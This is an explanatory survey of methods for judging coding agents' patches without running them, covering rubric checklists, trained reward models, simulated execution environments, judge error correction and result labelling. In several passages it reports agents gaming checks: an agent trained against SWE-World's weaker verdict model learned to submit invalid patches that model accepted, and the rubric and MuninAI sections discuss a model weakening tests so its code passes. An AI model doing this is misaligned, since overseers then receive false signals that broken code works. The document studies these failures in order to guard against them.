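A judge given a single yes-or-no question has to decide what matters. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) replaces that question with a checklist, or *rubric*, written for each task.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project, then writes the criteria under four headings: whether the change is small and in the right place, whether it meets the requirements, whether it avoids cheating (for example by weakening tests), and whether it should behave correctly when run. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A second model, GPT-5, reads a patch and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

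Suppose a checklist for a date-parsing bug has three criteria. The fix must accept dates without a year (weight 3), existing callers must get the same type of result (weight 2), and unrelated files should stay unchanged (weight 1). A patch that meets only the first and third scores 4/6, or 0.67. Unlike a test result, the scored checklist shows what is wrong with the patch.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on patches written by a small model, Qwen3-32B, for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They report an *AUC* of 0.886, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A weak model's wrong patches are probably easier to recognise than a leading model's.

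They also used the checklist scores to choose among 16 attempts at each task. With a second model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a random choice solved 39.6% of the tasks, and a perfect choice would have solved 65.6%. Choosing by checklist solved 54.2%, a little over half of the possible gain, while a judge that read only the task and the patch reached 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, a random choice solved 22.6%, choosing by checklist solved 40.6%, and a perfect choice would have solved 51.4%.

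Checklists sometimes reject patches that pass the tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed criteria in such cases from a sample of 100 tasks. It classified 54% as useful, for example because the patch had missed the root cause, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or at odds with the task. GPT-5 had also made the original judgements, so this isn't an independent check.

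The method removes the need to write tests and to run patches for grading, but it may still require environments. In the experiments, the agent that wrote the checklists could run commands in the benchmark's prepared sandboxes, although it could not see the tests that decide the official result.

### Models trained on test verdicts

A *reward model* scores another model's work, usually for use in training. SWE-RM, by Shum and colleagues, reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt at a task and judges whether the attempt succeeded, answering YES or NO. The score is the probability the model assigns to YES divided by the sum of the probabilities it assigns to YES and NO. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

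Shum and colleagues had agents attempt bug-fixing tasks from several collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, and labelled each attempt by running the tests. They found that they needed many examples to train a model to score attempts. With fewer than 5,000, choosing among more attempts could lower the share of tasks solved, because each extra attempt is another chance for the model to give a wrong solution a very high score. Only 12.5% of the records were short enough for a model that could read 32,000 tokens, compared with 99.5% for one that could read 128,000.

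Using the finished model to choose among 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task raised the share of tasks solved by Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and by Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Its AUC was 0.783 on Flash's attempts and 0.768 on Max's, so it scored a wrong attempt above a correct one in more than a fifth of comparisons.

A judge's ability to pick the best of several attempts is a limited measure of its quality. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that raised the share of tasks solved by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one was three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual chance of success. When Shum and colleagues used each model as the reward in training, one produced steady improvement and the other made the training collapse.

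SWE-RM removes the need for tests on new tasks and for the final test run, but the agent still needs a container to work in. SWE-RM's input includes the output of the agent's commands in that container, so its judgment of a patch may depend partly on results from running the code.

Dockerless, by Zeng and colleagues, also judges patches without a container. Its model reads the bug report, the reference patch and the candidate patch, and writes two to four questions, such as whether the change could break other parts of the project. For each question, a separate agent searches the project's files with read-only tools and returns an answer with evidence. The model then gives a verdict on the candidate patch. Zeng and colleagues trained the model on about 3,700 bug reports, keeping only the examples in which the verdict matched the test result.

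They compared it with other judges on 776 attempts, split evenly between successes and failures. The table gives the AUC as a percentage for SWE-bench Verified, which is all in Python, and for a benchmark that covers several languages.

| Judge | SWE-bench Verified | Several languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands Critic (trained) | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| DeepSWE Verifier (trained) | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| GLM-5 | 73.2 | 62.5 |
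| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| Dockerless (trained, searches the project) | 81.0 | 72.1 |

Searching the project seems to help, though the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the training. All but one of the judges did worse on the second benchmark, and GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model in Python, was not far above chance. Zeng and colleagues' judge doesn't need an environment and a test suite for each new task, but it needs a reference patch, which doesn't exist for a bug nobody has fixed yet.

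### Simulating the run

Without an environment to run code in, a coding agent lacks both the error messages and other output it normally works from and the final verdict on its code. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models to supply both.

Commands that only inspect or edit files, such as `ls` and `grep`, run normally because they don't need the project's packages installed. When the agent tries to run the project's code, the command goes to a *transition model*, which predicts the printed output, any error message, and the exit code, which indicates whether the command succeeded. When the agent submits its patch, a *verdict model* writes a predicted test report and then decides whether the patch passes.

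Both models read the bug report, a stronger model's analysis of the bug, the agent's current patch, the relevant code and the reference fix, which is hidden from the agent. The verdict model also reads the tests, so the method still needs tests even though it doesn't run them.

Sun and colleagues collected training data by having two strong models work in real containers on tasks from three existing collections and recording the output of each command and test run. They trained the transition model on 26,000 examples and the verdict model on 21,000. For each example, another model wrote out reasoning that led from the input to the known result, so that the trained models would learn to reason before answering. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 examples, the verdict model's accuracy was 71.2% with this reasoning and 57.8% without it.

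The final verdict model with 72 billion parameters agreed with the real test results 77.0% of the time, and the one with 32 billion agreed 75.4% of the time. GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model without this training, reached 76.8%. So even judges given the tests and the correct fix get almost one verdict in four wrong.

The published figures imply that the larger model accepted about 81% of the correct patches and 27% of the wrong ones. At those rates, two agents that solved 30% and 70% of the tasks would appear to solve about 43% and 65%. This distortion is smaller than GPT-4-turbo's on Java functions, but it would still make agents of similar ability hard to rank.

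The predicted command output was also imperfect. Sun and colleagues ran the same agent, based on MiniMax-M2.1, with real and simulated output, and graded all its patches with real tests. The agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with a real container, 60.2% when the larger transition model simulated the output, and 55.2% with the smaller one.

Sun and colleagues mainly use the system to train coding agents, which they evaluate by running real tests in containers. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it on stronger agents' successful attempts in the simulated environment raised this to 52.0%, and further training with the verdict model's decisions as the reward raised it to 55.0%. The agent solved 68.2% when it made eight attempts at each task and they submitted the one the verdict model rated highest.

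Most of the first jump probably comes from imitating stronger agents, since training on the same number of attempts from real containers gave 51.4%. The comparison does show that simulated attempts can be just as useful for training. According to Sun and colleagues, the verdict model reads the benchmark's own tests and reference fix when it chooses among the eight attempts. An agent facing a new bug would have neither, so the final figure of 68.2% doesn't show how well the system would do there, and it isn't comparable with scores from agents that work without this information.

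An agent trained against a predicted verdict can also learn to exploit the verdict model's errors. In a comparison run, Sun and colleagues used a verdict model that had not learned to reason first. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became much shorter because it had learned to submit invalid patches that the verdict model accepted.

With SWE-World, evaluators don't have to build and store an environment for each project or run untrusted code, but they do have to run two large language models. SWE-World helps most with projects that nobody can get to build. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects without checking whether the projects would run, whereas SWE-rebench, which requires working containers, covers 1,429 projects. However, the 77% accuracy was measured on projects that run, and nobody can check the predicted verdicts for projects that can't.

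## Choosing between running and not running

Agreement with test results shows how often a judge errs, but not how much an evaluator loses by using it instead of running code. Measuring that loss requires grading the same programs with both methods. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *R2E-Gym*, using a bug-fixing model they had trained. The model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. With 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the tasks. They used each method to look for the correct attempts.

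### Picking the best of 26 attempts

The first method ran each attempt's code against tests written by a testing agent, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for the job. The agent explored the project and wrote scripts of ten tests each, meant to reproduce the bug and cover edge cases. An attempt got one point for every generated test it passed. It got zero if it passed fewer of the project's existing tests than another attempt did, since that suggested it had broken something.

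The second method judged attempts without running code. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained on right and wrong attempts, read the bug report, the agent's full record and the final patch, then estimated the probability that the attempt was correct, much as SWE-RM does.

Running the code identified a correct attempt for 43.7% of the tasks, and reading it did so for 42.8%, but the two methods failed for different reasons.

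For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked right and wrong attempts. Many passed on the unrepaired code, so they hadn't reproduced the bug, and many failed on the reference fix because the tests had errors. *Toxic* tests, which pass a wrong fix and fail a right one, were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small group of tasks. That can be enough to rank a wrong fix first when few other tests separate the candidates.

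The reading model relied partly on surface cues. Correctness depends only on the patch, yet the share of tasks solved fell 5.2 points, to 37.6%, when the model saw the patch without the record of the agent's work. In one wrong SymPy attempt that it accepted, it gave the most attention to the agent's statements that its fix worked. Some of the drop probably came from losing real evidence, because the record also contains the output of commands the agent ran.

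Jain and colleagues then combined the methods. They kept only the attempts with the highest reading scores, dropped those that did worse on the existing tests, and ranked the rest by the number of generated tests passed, using the reading score to break ties. This solved 51.0% of the tasks and achieved about 55% of the possible gain over a single attempt, compared with about 30% for each method alone. Without the initial filtering by reading score, the combination solved 49.8%, perhaps because more weak attempts could then rank too high by passing toxic tests. With the existing tests but no generated ones, it solved 47.4%.

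Later comparisons have favoured reading attempts over running generated tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests for the same attempts that they graded by checklist. Choosing attempts by those tests solved 33.6% of the tasks for Qwen3-32B and 49.0% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, while choosing by checklist solved 40.6% and 54.2%. A simple combination of tests and checklists did better than either alone. Shum and colleagues report that an existing test-based method reached 54.6% on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM.

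These studies compare judges with the tests that an agent can write for a bug nobody has fixed yet. They provide little evidence about good human-written tests, because each study used the benchmark's own tests to determine which attempts were correct, so no judge could have beaten those tests.

Reading code to evaluate it can also take many tokens. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined method on 16 attempts per task by DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding agent. The reading model alone used about 850,000 tokens per task, as many as the agent had used to write all 16 attempts. *LatentSift* replaced the first reading with a score computed from the agent's internal activations, which cut the tokens used for checking by 62%. The share of tasks solved rose slightly, from 59.3% to 60.1%. With R2E-Gym's own agent, it rose from 46.6% to 47.7%, although a reading model trained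 for a different agent reached 49.7% there.

Generated tests cost more to write than a checklist but less to use. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.50 per task to write tests and $0.001 per attempt to run them, compared with $0.245 per task to write a checklist and $0.003 per attempt to grade with it. At those prices, tests are cheaper overall only beyond about 127 attempts per task. These figures exclude the work of building the environments.

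A judge can also read a record of what a program did instead of its code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), one model writes attack scripts, a sandbox runs them, and GPT-5.2 decides whether the recorded behaviour breaks a security requirement. GPT-5.2 was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% when it judged the source code. Judging a record is a narrower task because it covers one run rather than every possible run. But this method requires a working environment and isolation.

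### What a judge's errors do to a pass rate

A judge only needs to rank attempts to pick the best one, but measuring a pass rate requires more because the judge's errors change the rate.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct programs (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 80% of incorrect ones (its *specificity*). If 30% of a model's programs are correct, the judge accepts 80% of those (24% of all programs) and 20% of the incorrect ones (14% of all programs), giving a measured pass rate of 38%. If 90% of another model's programs are correct, the same calculation gives 72% plus 2%, or 74%. The judge overestimates the weaker model and underestimates the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 36.

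In general:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula gives (0.38 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.30 for the weak model and (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.90 for the strong one. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

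The evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by running a random sample of the programs. Suppose the weak model wrote 1,000 programs and the evaluator runs 200 of them. Sixty pass, and the judge had accepted 48 of those, so its sensitivity is 48/60, or 0.8. The other 140 fail, and the judge had rejected 112 of those, so its specificity is 112/140, also 0.8. The sample has to include programs the judge rejected, because otherwise the evaluator can't tell how many correct programs were rejected. The tests must also be sound, because the correction assumes their results are right.

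The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge's verdicts and both measured rates are uncertain, and dividing by 0.6 increases that uncertainty. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate of 30% in this example is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The 200 programs that the evaluator ran also have a pass rate of 30%, but that rate is uncertain by only about 6 points. For a single model, then, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and report the sample's pass rate.

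PPI++, a different correction described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), makes better use of both. It starts from the pass rate in the sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's acceptance rate on the other programs differs from its rate on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. In the example, this reduces the uncertainty to about 5.5 points, as much as running about 70 more programs would. If judging 800 programs costs less than running 70, the judge is worth using.

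### When the correction fails

The older formula saves more work when an evaluator measures the judge's two rates once and reuses them for every later model. This is valid only if the rates are the same for all the models.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the evaluator measured the judge's error rates on model A, which solves 40% of the tasks, and found that the judge accepts 80% of correct programs and rejects 80% of wrong ones. Model B solves only 30%, but its wrong programs look convincing and the judge accepts half of them. The judge therefore accepts 44% of A's programs and 59% of B's. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives 40% for A and 65% for B, which widens the worse model's lead from 15 points to 25.

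Fiedler found the same failure in real data. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts as judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. With separate rates for each model, the interval no longer wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points.

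There are reasons to expect this with code. Judges miss more of a strong programmer's mistakes, and all eight judges that Crupi and colleagues tested underrated human-written programs. Judges' error rates also depend on the tasks and the prompt. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the share of correct programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected ranged from about 23% to 40% across three benchmarks and three prompts. Rates measured on short functions therefore shouldn't be applied to another benchmark.

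The correction also breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it divides by their sum minus 1, which is called *Youden's index*, or J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts everything. He et al. had agents predict whether patches would pass their tests, on two sets in which half the patches were right. Claude Opus 4.8, working without their added software, was correct on 70% of one set and 66% of the other, which implies a J of about 0.39 and 0.31. GLM-5 was correct on 55% and 49%, so its J was about 0.09 on the first set and slightly negative on the second. Dividing by 0.09 makes every measurement error about eleven times as large.

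A reported failure rate of zero can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in a batch of transactions by AI agents. A judge that misses most failures could easily report none, so the zero puts no upper limit on the true failure rate unless someone independently labels examples.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models.

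### Four questions for the evaluator

The choice depends on the purpose of the verdict, the tests available, whether the code can run in isolation, and the cost of a false pass. The purpose comes first:

| Purpose | Choice it favours | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Run every program, or a random sample from each model | Faulty tests and environments also distort rankings |
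| Training a model | Run where environments exist, and use a trained judge elsewhere | The model can learn to exploit the judge's errors |
| Filtering many attempts | Judge first, then run the survivors | The judge discards some right programs, and long records are expensive to read |
| Releasing code | Run it, then have somebody review it | Review is slow, and reviewers disagree |

Ranking is the worst use for an uncorrected judge, since its errors shrink the gaps between scores and can reverse them. Training tolerates more error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, with random errors, a model improves if the checker's J is above zero and gets worse if it is below. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this by corrupting test verdicts. The model's best score was 0.892 with 5% of right programs rejected and 5% of wrong ones accepted, 0.869 with 30% of each, and 0.781 with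 50% of each, which makes the reward random. Most of these settings had only one training run.

Real errors aren't random, though, and a model can learn to produce whatever a judge wrongly accepts, as happened with SWE-World's simpler verdict model. Zeng and colleagues avoided such a collapse when they trained a model first by imitation and then with either real tests or their Dockerless judge as the reward. The final scores were 62.4% with tests and 62.0% with the judge on SWE-bench Verified, and 51.3% and 50.0% on a benchmark in several languages. These scores overstate how close the two rewards are, because imitation alone had already reached 60.6% and 47.7%. Training with the judge produced about three quarters of the gain from tests on the first benchmark and under two thirds on the second.

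A test suite is usable if the reference solution passes, an empty solution fails, and other correct solutions pass too. An evaluator with such a suite has little reason to judge code by reading it. Weak tests may still be good enough for training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training on a suite that accepted some wrong programs did little damage on average, but close to half of the reward given wrongly went to programs with real bugs.

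If there is no test suite, an agent can write tests, and the evaluator should keep only those that fail on the old code and pass on a known fix. If nobody has fixed the bug, the evaluator can't do the second check, so toxic tests can get through. This is a reason to combine the tests with a judge, as Jain and colleagues did.

Isolation is rarely the main obstacle to running short functions. A sandbox for all of HumanEval starts in under a minute of machine time, so the danger of the code is a weak reason not to run it. Many large projects, however, have no environment in which they run. For such cases, *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) proposes letting a judge that compares two programs answer "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear", so that it doesn't have to guess. A fixed format for the judge's reasoning can also help. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), one improved Claude Opus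 4.5's accuracy on this kind of comparison by about ten points, but took 2.8 times as many steps. But nobody can measure the judge's error rates on projects that don't run.

A false pass does little harm if somebody catches it later, but a lot if the program goes straight into use. Given 1,000 programs of which 300 are right, the invented 80% judge accepts 240 right programs and 140 wrong ones, so 37% of the accepted programs are wrong. If 900 were right, less than 3% of the accepted programs would be wrong, so the same judge may be acceptable for a strong model on easy tasks.

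Running only the 380 accepted programs would catch the 140 wrong ones, as far as the tests can detect them, and save 620 runs. It would also miss the 60 right programs that the judge rejected. That is acceptable for an evaluator who needs a few working programs, but not for one who needs a pass rate. In training, He and colleagues consider a false pass worse than a false fail, because a false fail only wastes an attempt, whereas a false pass rewards a mistake that the model may then repeat.

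### Compiling, linting and labelling the result

Software can check code without running it or asking a model about it. A *linter* looks for syntax errors and suspicious patterns, and a compiler for a language with declared types also checks that the types fit together. Both are quick, give the same answer every time and need no test suite. If a program doesn't compile with the right versions of the compiler and libraries, it is certainly wrong, so these checks make a good first filter.

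Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, built them into a research assistant that writes code for scientists. The programming language determines the check, and the model has no say in it, because it would have an incentive to choose the easiest one. Every result carries a label:

| Label | Language | What the check finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linted | R | Syntax errors, some bad patterns | Type errors, and anything that goes wrong when the code runs |
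| Compiled | C++ | Syntax and type errors | Crashes and wrong results |
| Executed | Python | Crashes during the run | A wrong variable, formula or unit |

Without the label, a user who receives R code could assume someone had run it. For charts, the first two checks are nearly useless, because a script that plots the wrong column passes both.

The sandbox is active from the first import, because importing a Python file runs the code in it. When a program fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it, and the system stops early if the same error comes back. The repair loop never uses tests the model wrote during repair, because the model could weaken them to make its code pass.

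"Executed" means only that the program ran without an error. The version of `has_close_elements` without `sorted` would get this label even though it gives wrong answers. An evaluator therefore needs two more labels, one for programs that passed a test suite and one for programs that only a judge accepted. The evaluator should also report the share of programs with each label next to the overall score. If one model's programs mostly passed tests and another's were mostly accepted by a judge, their scores measure different things, even if both are 60%.
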